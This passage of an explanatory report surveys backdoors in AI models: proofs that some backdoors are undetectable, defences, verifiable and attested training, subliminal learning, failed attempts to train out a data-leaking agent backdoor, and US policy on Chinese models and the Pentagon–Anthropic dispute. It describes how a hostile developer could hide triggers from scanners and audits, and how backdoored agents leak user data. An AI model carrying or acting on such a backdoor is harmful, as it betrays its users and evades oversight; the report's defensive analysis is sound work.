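| Lock in a transformer (2024) | Language model | All weights | Limited computing power, which stops the inspector from opening the lock | None, since the lock itself may be visible |
| Colliding inputs (2026) | Deep network with a random, frozen first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power | None, though keeping others from using the backdoor needs hard lattice problems | The same network with a genuinely random first layer |
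| Pattern under noise (2026) | Trained image classifier | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard, and the classifier is seldom close to undecided | The original with noise added |
| Strengthened direction (2026) | Trained image classifier | All weights, but no clean network | An unproved conjecture | An ordinarily trained network |

### Which models a defender can protect

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an easier job. Their defender decides whether a particular input is a trigger as it arrives, rather than judging a model in the abstract.

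They also define this as a game. The attacker chooses an original function, f, from a class of functions. The referee then picks a trigger at random, and the attacker produces a second function, f*, which gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which pair it received.

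The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it beforehand could swap the roles of the original and backdoored functions. Take the class of functions that return "yes" on exactly one input. The attacker could choose as the original the function that returns "yes" on the trigger, and as the backdoored one a function that returns "yes" on a different input. The backdoored function would then look like any other member of the class, and the defender could do no better than guess at random.

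If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible combination of yes and no. Functions of the form "is x greater than some threshold?" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold gives yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one. For a class of VC dimension d, the best defence fails with a probability roughly proportional to d × ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which the backdoor changes the output. The defender therefore wins reliably when that fraction is far smaller than one in d.

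A rarer backdoor is easier to catch here, even though rare triggers were hard to find in the third section, because this defender already has the suspicious input and only has to check it. The defender collects the function's own outputs on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from them, and runs it on the suspicious input. If the backdoor is rare enough, the sample will probably contain no triggers, so the new function gives the output that f would have given. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, and if most of the new functions give a different output from the one being checked, the input is probably a trigger.

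Learnability matters because the defence works by relearning the honest behaviour from examples. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient method can learn any function in the class this way, an efficient defence exists. The guarantee is weak for large neural networks because their VC dimension grows at least about as fast as the number of weights. With billions of weights, the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect less than one input in billions. The general defence also takes exponential time.

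Some classes have a faster defence that requires no learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible end points, the inputs are random strings of 0s and 1s, and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a trillion. The defender can reject any input that takes 20 or more questions. A random input reaches any particular end point that deep less than once in a million times, so an honest tree causes a false alarm on at most about one input in 1,000. Because the backdoor changes so few answers, the honest and backdoored trees must together ask at least 40 questions about the trigger. The honest tree will almost always ask fewer than 20 of these, so the backdoored tree must ask more than 20, and the defender rejects the trigger. This defence looks at how the tree reaches its answer, without running it on any other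 input.

If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, there is no efficient defence against backdoors in general programs. In the proof, the original program uses a secret key to compute answers that look random. The attacker damages the key so that it no longer yields the answer at the trigger, writes in a wrong answer, and obfuscates the result. The proof also uses a halfway version, which has the damaged key but the correct answer written in. It behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two impossible to tell apart. Nobody can tell the halfway version from the backdoored one either, because nobody can work out the missing answer from the damaged key. The defence therefore fails even when the defender has the complete program and the trigger.

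### Do the theorems reach released models?

Together, these results show that no efficient inspection method can determine, for every model, whether it has a backdoor, assuming that the cryptography holds. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. They are right that a backdoor is possible, but the theorems don't establish how likely one is in any particular model.

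None of the white-box proofs covers a language model that its developer trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. The 2022 proofs need a layer of random numbers that training never changes, but a language model's layers change throughout training. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense, and they think this could make it harder to detect a model that has become deceptive by accident. A hostile developer could depart from ordinary training, but one who used formal obfuscation would still have to make the model fast enough to sell.

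The 2026 papers narrow the gap. Four years earlier, the white-box constructions covered only a single hidden layer, and now a proof covers the final layers of a modern image network. But no paper combines a proof, a normally trained network and a natural honest model for comparison. The three papers also tested only images, where a trigger can be a small change to many pixels at once. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, and a coding agent has to produce a long, working program instead of one label out of ten.

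A hostile developer has little need for these theorems to hide a backdoor today. The scanners in the last section already miss some ordinary backdoors, including one that changes a single character of a web address, and a developer who knows how a scanner works can often train a model to evade it. The theorems matter more in the long run, because they mean that scanners will never catch every backdoor, however much they improve.

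They also apply only to finding a backdoor before it acts. A signature can keep an inspector from triggering a secret upload, but the user of a downloaded model can still block the upload when the attacker triggers it.

### Intent is not in the weights

Even if someone overcame all these obstacles and could describe exactly what a model does on every input and how, the description would not show what the developer intended, because two developers with different intentions can release the same weights. For Qwen3-Coder, the description might include how often the model leaves out the check on who owns a secret when the customer is a Hong Kong democracy group, and which internal associations lead to that, but not whether anyone at Alibaba wanted this to happen.

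The colliding inputs of Bogdanov and colleagues are the clearest example. An honest developer could draw the same random table as a hostile one. Their files would be identical, and the only difference would be that the hostile developer had kept a copy of z. Even someone who had kept it might have a good reason, because Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using the same list to prove who trained a model. When a network's weights vary unusually strongly in one direction, Eggen and colleagues know of no general way to tell whether the cause is a planted pattern or something the network learned.

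Weights can still be evidence of intent, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

odds of hostility after inspection = odds before × (chance that a hostile developer's model has this feature ÷ chance that an honest developer's model has it)

An inspector might start out thinking there is a 1 in 20 chance that a developer is hostile (all figures here are invented). The inspector finds weaker code for certain customers, but believes an honest company under the same censorship law would ship that fault just as often, so the chance stays at 1 in 20. If the inspector instead finds a working signature checker, which 1 in 10 hostile developers might include but only 1 in 1,000 honest ones, the finding is 100 times as likely with a hostile developer, and the chance of hostility rises to about 84%. A mechanism that training would almost never produce by accident is strong evidence that somebody designed it,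 but not of who did or why.

A perfect description of what a model does would be enough for a customer to decide whether to use it, since they could avoid the model or work around the fault. The description would help less in deciding whether to trust the developer's next model. A developer who introduced the fault by accident may fix it once someone points it out, but one who planted it has a reason to hide the next one better.

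## Can open training records or further training make up for what inspection misses?

An inspector starts with a finished model, which a hostile developer may have prepared for the inspection. If the developer published its training records, outsiders could instead check how the model was made. Users could also alter the model to disable a backdoor, even if nobody has found one.

### What publishing everything leaves to trust

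Open-source software is the usual precedent for publishing everything. Programmers can read the code, and with a reproducible build anyone can rebuild the program from it and check that the result matches the published program bit for bit. A developer who added something to the program that was not in the published code would be easy to catch.

Fully open models, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus, come with their weights, all or most of their training data, and the code used to train them. Zingg and colleagues argue that this openness gives users much less protection than open-source code does.

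One reason is that nobody can read all the data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that processed about 400 billion tokens in training. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 2,000 years to read that much text. A few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, and they don't have to contain the planted text word for word.

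Clean training data would not show that the model is safe either, because the published weights may not have come from that data. Repeating the training normally produces slightly different weights even with the same data, so a mismatch would not show that the developer used different data. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training of a leading model anyway.

The table adapts Zingg and colleagues' comparison of what users have to take on trust.

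| Question | Closed model on a hosted service | Fully open model, run by the user | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the version that people tested? | The provider's word | The user can check the file's hash | The user can check the file's hash |
| Did it come from the stated ingredients? | The provider's word | The developer's word | Anyone can rebuild it and compare |
| Do the ingredients hide anything? | The provider's word | The data may hide a backdoor that nobody has noticed | Enough competent people must have read the code |
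| Whose other work does it depend on? | Often unknown | The makers of any models that wrote training data | The makers of libraries and build tools |
| Can it change later? | Yes, on any day | Only if the user downloads a new version | Only if the user installs an update |

Open training data becomes much more useful once somebody has a suspicion to check, although Zingg and colleagues are right that searching it blind is nearly hopeless. A computer can search 400 billion tokens for a known phrase. If a scanner recovered a trigger, investigators could look for the documents that trained the model to respond to it and see where they came from, which would help to tell an outside poisoner from a hostile developer. This works only if the published data is what the developer used.

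The models that people most often suspect, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, have open weights, but their developers keep the training data and process private. That is weak evidence of hostility, because honest companies also have reasons for secrecy. For example, published data makes it easy for copyright holders to prove that a developer used their work.

### Checking that the weights came from the data

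Training does not repeat exactly, because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 back to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train models split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of GPU split them differently. Over a whole training run, the tiny rounding differences accumulate and produce different weights.

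An early method called proof-of-learning tolerates these differences. The developer saves copies of the weights during training, and a checker repeats some of the steps between copies and accepts results that are close enough to the saved weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, point out that a dishonest developer can exploit this tolerance to forge the record.

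Verifiable training removes the differences, so a checker can insist on identical weights. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, the trainer calculates with extra digits and then rounds, recording which way it rounded in close cases so that an auditor with a different GPU can round the same way. Both sides save the weights at regular intervals and compute hashes of them. If the final hashes differ, they compare the copies from halfway through, then keep halving the stretch that contains the first difference. With 1,024 saved copies, ten comparisons are enough to find the interval where the two runs first differ, and a judge has to repeat only that interval. The team tested this on an image network with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2, an old language model, with 117 million.

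Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn have gone much further with Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters. Their software does every sum in the same order on all the hardware it supports, so anyone can repeat one training step on a home computer and compare the result with a published hash. Repeating the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so the company wants many volunteers to check different steps. The fixed order made training about five times slower than usual. Partly for that reason, Open-1B trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo model and does worse on benchmarks.

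The volunteers would have to check nearly every step. By the paper's figures, the run had roughly 86,000 steps. If a hostile developer had added text to 250 of them, a random check of 1% of the steps would find at least one of them about 92% of the time. But the 250 poisoned documents in Souly's experiment would fit into less than a tenth of a single step. Poison that concentrated might not work well, but a developer could edit the weights directly between two steps. A 1% check would miss a single bad step 99% of the time. The volunteers also depend on Gensyn's library of operations, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary.

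A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a developer prove that it ran a stated procedure on a fixed dataset without revealing the data or the weights, so nobody else would have to repeat the training. Such proofs are quick to check but extremely slow to make. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, proving as many steps as Open-1B's training used, one after another, would take about two and a half years, even if each step were no bigger than VGG-11's. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step for training a small adapter, but that proof doesn't cover the base model's training.

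Liang and colleagues' own system is faster because it does not prove how the model was trained. The developer commits to a set of weights before an auditor picks the test questions, so it cannot tune the model to those questions. The developer then proves the model's score on them. The main calculations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. A backdoor will not affect the score unless the questions contain its trigger.

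Attested training relies on hardware instead. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor signs a report containing a hash of the code it loads there, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The report also includes hashes, supplied by the training code, of the data it used and the weights it produced. A developer who changes any of them invalidates the report. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 this way and fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Common operations took less than 11% longer.

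The user then has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, which made the chips, but a hostile developer may have those chips in its own building, where it could tamper with them. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their analysis. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that NVIDIA did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated tampering. Srivastava and colleagues warn that extracting the secret key from even one GPU would destroy the guarantee. Attested training is therefore more convincing if the machines belong to a cloud company that the user trusts.

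Scale is becoming less of an obstacle. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the GPU version as limited to one GPU at a time. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that extends the protection across several linked GPUs, which is still far fewer than the hundreds or thousands needed to train a leading model.

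| Method | Largest example | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Size matters little, since a developer can forge the record | Still the developer |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | VGG-11, at about 15 minutes per step | The cryptography, and whoever vouches for the hidden data |
| Verifiable training | Open-1B, with 1.61 billion parameters | Auditors who between them repeat every step, and the makers of their software |
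| Attested training | 124 million parameters from scratch, or 8 billion for fine-tuning | The chip makers, and whoever has the machines |

All four methods check whether the weights came from the declared data, but a developer can declare poisoned data. If an outsider has slipped poisoned documents into an honest developer's dataset, a perfect audit will confirm that the model trained on them. Donaghy and colleagues write that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present. That is too strong, because an auditor can know what a model was trained on without knowing what it learned.

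Verification does more against a hostile developer, which must either give up the backdoor or leave the poison in the published data, where somebody may find it. The developer can still claim that a stranger planted the poison, or train several copies in private and publish only the record of the one that suits it best. Zingg and colleagues suggest a partial answer, in which the developer publishes a hash of the whole dataset in advance and a public source of random numbers then determines which documents are used and in what order. To be sure that enough poisoned documents were selected, the developer would have to plant more of them, which would make them easier to find.

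### Does a hosted service run the model that auditors tested?

An audit of a model's training does little for customers of a hosted service if the company then runs a different model. Customers can compare the service's behaviour and benchmark scores with the audited model's, but the company could switch back to the audited model whenever it recognised a test.

Better evidence would tie each answer to a fixed set of weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues' hardware reports can do this for single questions and whole conversations. A zero-knowledge proof can do it without special hardware, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system designed to handle models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. With either method, an auditor could test the weights privately and publish their hash, so that customers could check that their answers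 came from the same weights.

Such a proof would stop a hostile provider from changing the weights after the audit, even for a single customer. It would also have to cover the standing instructions, since changing those alone altered Grok's behaviour overnight. It would not reveal a backdoor already in the weights when the auditor tested them.

### Traits that travel in generated data

Even fully open models are often trained on text that other models wrote. For example, the mathematics and coding data used to train NVIDIA's Nemotron models after pre-training consists largely of such text. Reading it carefully may not be enough to make it safe.

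In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest and asked it for its favourite animal. The student often named the teacher's favourite, although its training data never mentioned animals. The main condition was that the teacher and student share a base model.

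Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model and 10,000 lists of numbers. The share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the best adapter size, but only to 12.9% when they left out the standing instruction the student had seen during training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

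A company that fine-tunes a Qwen model on text from another copy of the same model meets the main condition, while a developer that trains its own base model from scratch does not. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so their results do not show whether a backdoor could spread this way. Still, a trait that appears only under a particular standing instruction is already somewhat like a backdoor. Where the conditions hold, the teacher model's developer could affect a student model even if the student's developer is honest and has published all of its training data.

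### Training the backdoor away

Users who cannot check a model's history can still train it further on clean data to try to remove any backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on their leaking web agent under favorable conditions, using a clean version of the same dataset they had used to plant the backdoor. The agent still leaked data in every triggered task. Training on up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly of general tool use, did not fix their customer-service agent either.

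They also tried reinforcement learning, training the customer-service agent on 200 clean tasks and rewarding it for completing them. Its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but it still leaked data in more than 99% of triggered tasks. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the agent never lost any reward for leaking. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and completed the task would have received the full reward.

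In the fine-tuning tests, between a quarter and half of the training examples used to plant the backdoor were poisoned, far more than an outsider could normally arrange. A backdoor planted with a smaller share of poisoned examples may be easier to remove, as it was in the experiment by Sanderson's team. Clean fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable precaution against an outside poisoner, but a hostile developer can poison as many examples as it likes and, as Zhan's team showed, prepare the backdoor to survive clean fine-tuning.

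A user who doesn't know the trigger usually can't tell whether the treatment worked. Hirundo could measure its altered model's progress because it knew which customers to test. Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining from scratch can reliably remove a flaw, and a user who distrusts the developer would need someone else to do the retraining.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without searching for them, which it compares to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. It proves that this works for certain kinds of task, even against backdoors that nobody could detect. Two of the paper's four authors had also helped to invent the undetectable backdoors of 2022.

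The idea comes from an old trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but keeps only the last two digits, so that 77 + 65 gives 42. It gets 15% of questions wrong, scattered at random. To find 17 + 25, a user can pick a random number, such as 60. The program adds it to 17, which gives 77, and subtracts it from 25, which gives 65 (−35 plus 100). Adding the two results gives 42, and the program is never given the original question. Any single attempt may fail, but the most common answer over many attempts with different random numbers is almost certainly right.

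A hostile developer chooses which inputs the model gets wrong, so the user needs to ask questions that the developer could not have singled out. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to do this when the correct answers nearly follow a linear rule, in which each variable adds a fixed amount per unit. To get the answer for an input that may be a trigger, the user picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, asks the model about those two, and extends the line through its answers to the original input. If the model gives 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5, the answer at position 10 should be 21, whatever the model would have answered there.

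The user has to draw the two inputs so that each, taken alone, looks like any other random input. The developer can corrupt the model's answers to only a small share of random inputs, or the model would fail an ordinary accuracy test. If that share is 5%, at most 10% of the pairs include a corrupted answer, so the user can repeat the procedure and take the median. Asking about inputs very close to the suspicious one would not work, because the developer could corrupt the answers to all of them without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy.

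This defence needs no new training data, but it magnifies small errors. In the basic version, for a rule with n input variables, the model must usually be 20n times as precise as the user needs, or 2,000 times for 100 variables. A refined version magnifies errors less. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials, which describe curves, but the errors then grow quickly as the curves become more complex.

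For yes-or-no inputs, a user can clean a whole model at once if the correct answers nearly follow a Fourier-heavy function, which is one made up of a few strong patterns. Examples include short decision trees and rules that depend on only a handful of the inputs. A model that is accurate enough must contain those patterns, wherever its errors are. The user can therefore find the patterns by querying the model, then estimate each pattern's weight from fresh examples with trustworthy answers.

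The proofs cover a hostile developer as well as an outside poisoner, because their only assumption about the model is its accuracy, which the user can measure. The method doesn't require access to the weights, so it could work on a hosted service. The main assumption is that the task's correct answers nearly follow a rule of the right kind. The results also assume that inputs are spread evenly over their possible range. The cleaned model can still make mistakes, but the developer can no longer choose whom they affect. Goldwasser and colleagues define success as getting essentially the same model whether or not the supplier was hostile, which is close to a mathematical version of the honest-developer test.

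Writing software does not follow any known rule of this kind, and a user who knew one would have little need for a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day protect real models. Users can already apply the same idea, though without a proof that it works, by removing their organisation's name, its country and the date from requests, so that the model receives what anyone else might send. That would disable a trigger that depends on those details, but not one that depends on the subject of the work.

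## How do governments decide that a developer is a threat?

A government, like any other buyer, can test an AI model and scan its weights, but a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor. Officials still have to decide whose models their agencies and contractors may run, so they rely on what they know about the developer.

In 2026, two US congressional committees warned against Chinese open-weight models, mainly because of the developers' ties to Beijing. The same year, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, even though Anthropic is an American company and the Pentagon had given it a Top Secret facility clearance.

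### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published their *Joint Investigation Report* on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months their committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They had also held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academic researchers. According to the report, the inquiry focused on the models' origin, data and training, whether their developers had copied American models, and how companies acquire the Chinese models.

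American companies already use Chinese models for a lot of routine work. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken a law.

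The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to trace than equipment on a cell tower, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

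The comparison with Huawei works well for cost and timing, because a model gets harder to replace once other software depends on it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. But Huawei's customers needed software updates from Huawei, and a hostile manufacturer could use an update to change what its equipment does. Downloaded model weights keep working without updates, and the developer cannot change them.

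One of the report's five findings is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is equally true of models from every other country, so it counts against Chinese models in particular only if their developers are more likely to hide something. The chairmen think they are, mainly because these developers answer to the Chinese government. The report has a classified annex and the committees received classified briefings, so the committees may have evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

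*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main proposals among the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for where models come from, and an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product. They also want Chinese models to be systematically evaluated, and barred from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

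### Which of the stated risks need a hostile developer?

Most of the dangers that the chairmen describe in detail would exist even if every Chinese developer were honest with its users.

Cheap hacking ability is the clearest example. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They estimate that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American company that published equally capable weights would create the same danger, and barring Airbnb from using a Chinese model would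 not stop a criminal from downloading it.

Users can also become dependent on a developer that isn't hostile. The chairmen describe Chinese companies that sell at a loss with state support, and new licences that require some large customers to negotiate separate terms. Honest companies also offer low prices to win customers and raise them later. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would cut foreign users off from new versions but leave them with the weights they already had.

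The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly distinguishes the Chinese government's direct use of AI systems from the spread of Chinese systems abroad. It argues that widespread adoption can create dependence and embed security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The Chinese government could exploit a weakness that nobody planted, so the risk from a hostile state remains even if the developer is honest.

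The third danger is copying through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The chairmen accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distill American models. The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory about distillation in September 2026. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They recommended that American developers detect the copying, change how their models respond to it and share information.

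The advisory is about copying, which harms rival developers. It is not evidence that Chinese models contain backdoors, which would harm the models' own users. A company that opens fraudulent accounts is probably somewhat less trustworthy in general, but copying gives it a better product, while planting a backdoor risks losing its customers.

The remaining risk, hidden behaviour aimed at chosen users, does require an adversary, though not necessarily the developer. Official tests are less able to measure it than any of the other risks.

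### What official evaluations test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, evaluates leading Chinese models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered performance, cost, security, adoption and censorship. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI and Britain's AISI focused on hacking when they tested its successor in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a comparison of the model's overall ability with that of leading American models. For Zhipu's GLM-5.2, CAISI set out to assess capabilities, security and safeguards.

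These evaluations don't include a search for hidden triggers, but they are still useful for assessing dangers that don't depend on a hostile developer. Testing a model's hacking skill helps officials judge how much damage a criminal could do with it, and CAISI's earlier hijacking tests found a large gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones.

More systematic evaluation could also check whether a model treats some customers differently from others, as CrowdStrike and Booz Allen reported of Chinese coding models. A government is well placed to check this because it can run a downloaded model on its own files, using its agencies' real names.

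### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

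On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use another law to force it to supply Claude, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

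The Pentagon set out its reasons for the designation in a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

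Michael raised the possibility of hidden biases and backdoors in his memorandum, but the Pentagon's stated reasons did not include the discovery of any in Claude's weights. The government's record did not even include an explanation of how a backdoor would work.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. A central question was whether a developer has to be an adversary to count as one.

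| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court's decision | Anthropic does not meet the definition (California, 27 August) | Anthropic meets it, whatever its motives (Washington, 25 September) |
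| Designation in November 2026 | Set aside | In force |

In the California case, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. According to the evidence, Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Changing the model requires a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

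Judge Rita Lin concluded that the only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was "trust", and that the government distrusted Anthropic largely because the company had publicly criticised the Pentagon. She ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for protected speech and violated Anthropic's right to a fair process. She found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, and the government was still discussing the use of Mythos, Anthropic's newer model.

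Lin also noted that the government had not explained why the Pentagon's own tests would fail to find hidden biases. A hidden trigger could cause the tests to miss them, but any competitor's model could have one too, so this possibility is not a reason to exclude only Anthropic.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the broader law. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's training shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and reasoned that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the Pentagon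 considered necessary and authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

Much of the disagreement was about the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, without implying bad intent, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

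The majority's concern is reasonable for a buyer. If a model refuses an order in wartime, the military has the same problem whether or not the developer acted on principle. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

But Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, and the Pentagon could check for refusals before deploying a new version. Lin agreed that it was also free to buy from someone else. This harm does not depend on hostility under the honest-developer test, because an honest company with the same principles would impose the same limits. The appeals ruling puts such a company in the same legal category as a saboteur, even though the Pentagon can plan around a published restriction, unlike a hidden trigger.

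On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. After the California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

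### Rules by origin or by behaviour

A rule that bars models from certain countries is simple, and officials can apply it without proving that any model has a backdoor. This is an advantage because a good backdoor is hard to find, and officials who wait for proof might not get it until an attack. A country's laws and its government's power over companies are also legitimate evidence of how likely a developer is to act against foreign users.

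Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how the model is used. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, a backdoor in a weapons system would cost $10 billion and switching to another developer's model would cost $20 million. The switch pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a backdoor by more than 0.2 percentage points. If a delivery company would lose $20 million from a backdoor and switching would cost $2 million, the chance would have to fall by more than 10 percentage points. A government could therefore reasonably bar a model from weapons work but allow it to summarise customer complaints, based on the same evidence about the developer. The calculation has to use the difference in risk between the two models, because the replacement could have a backdoor too.

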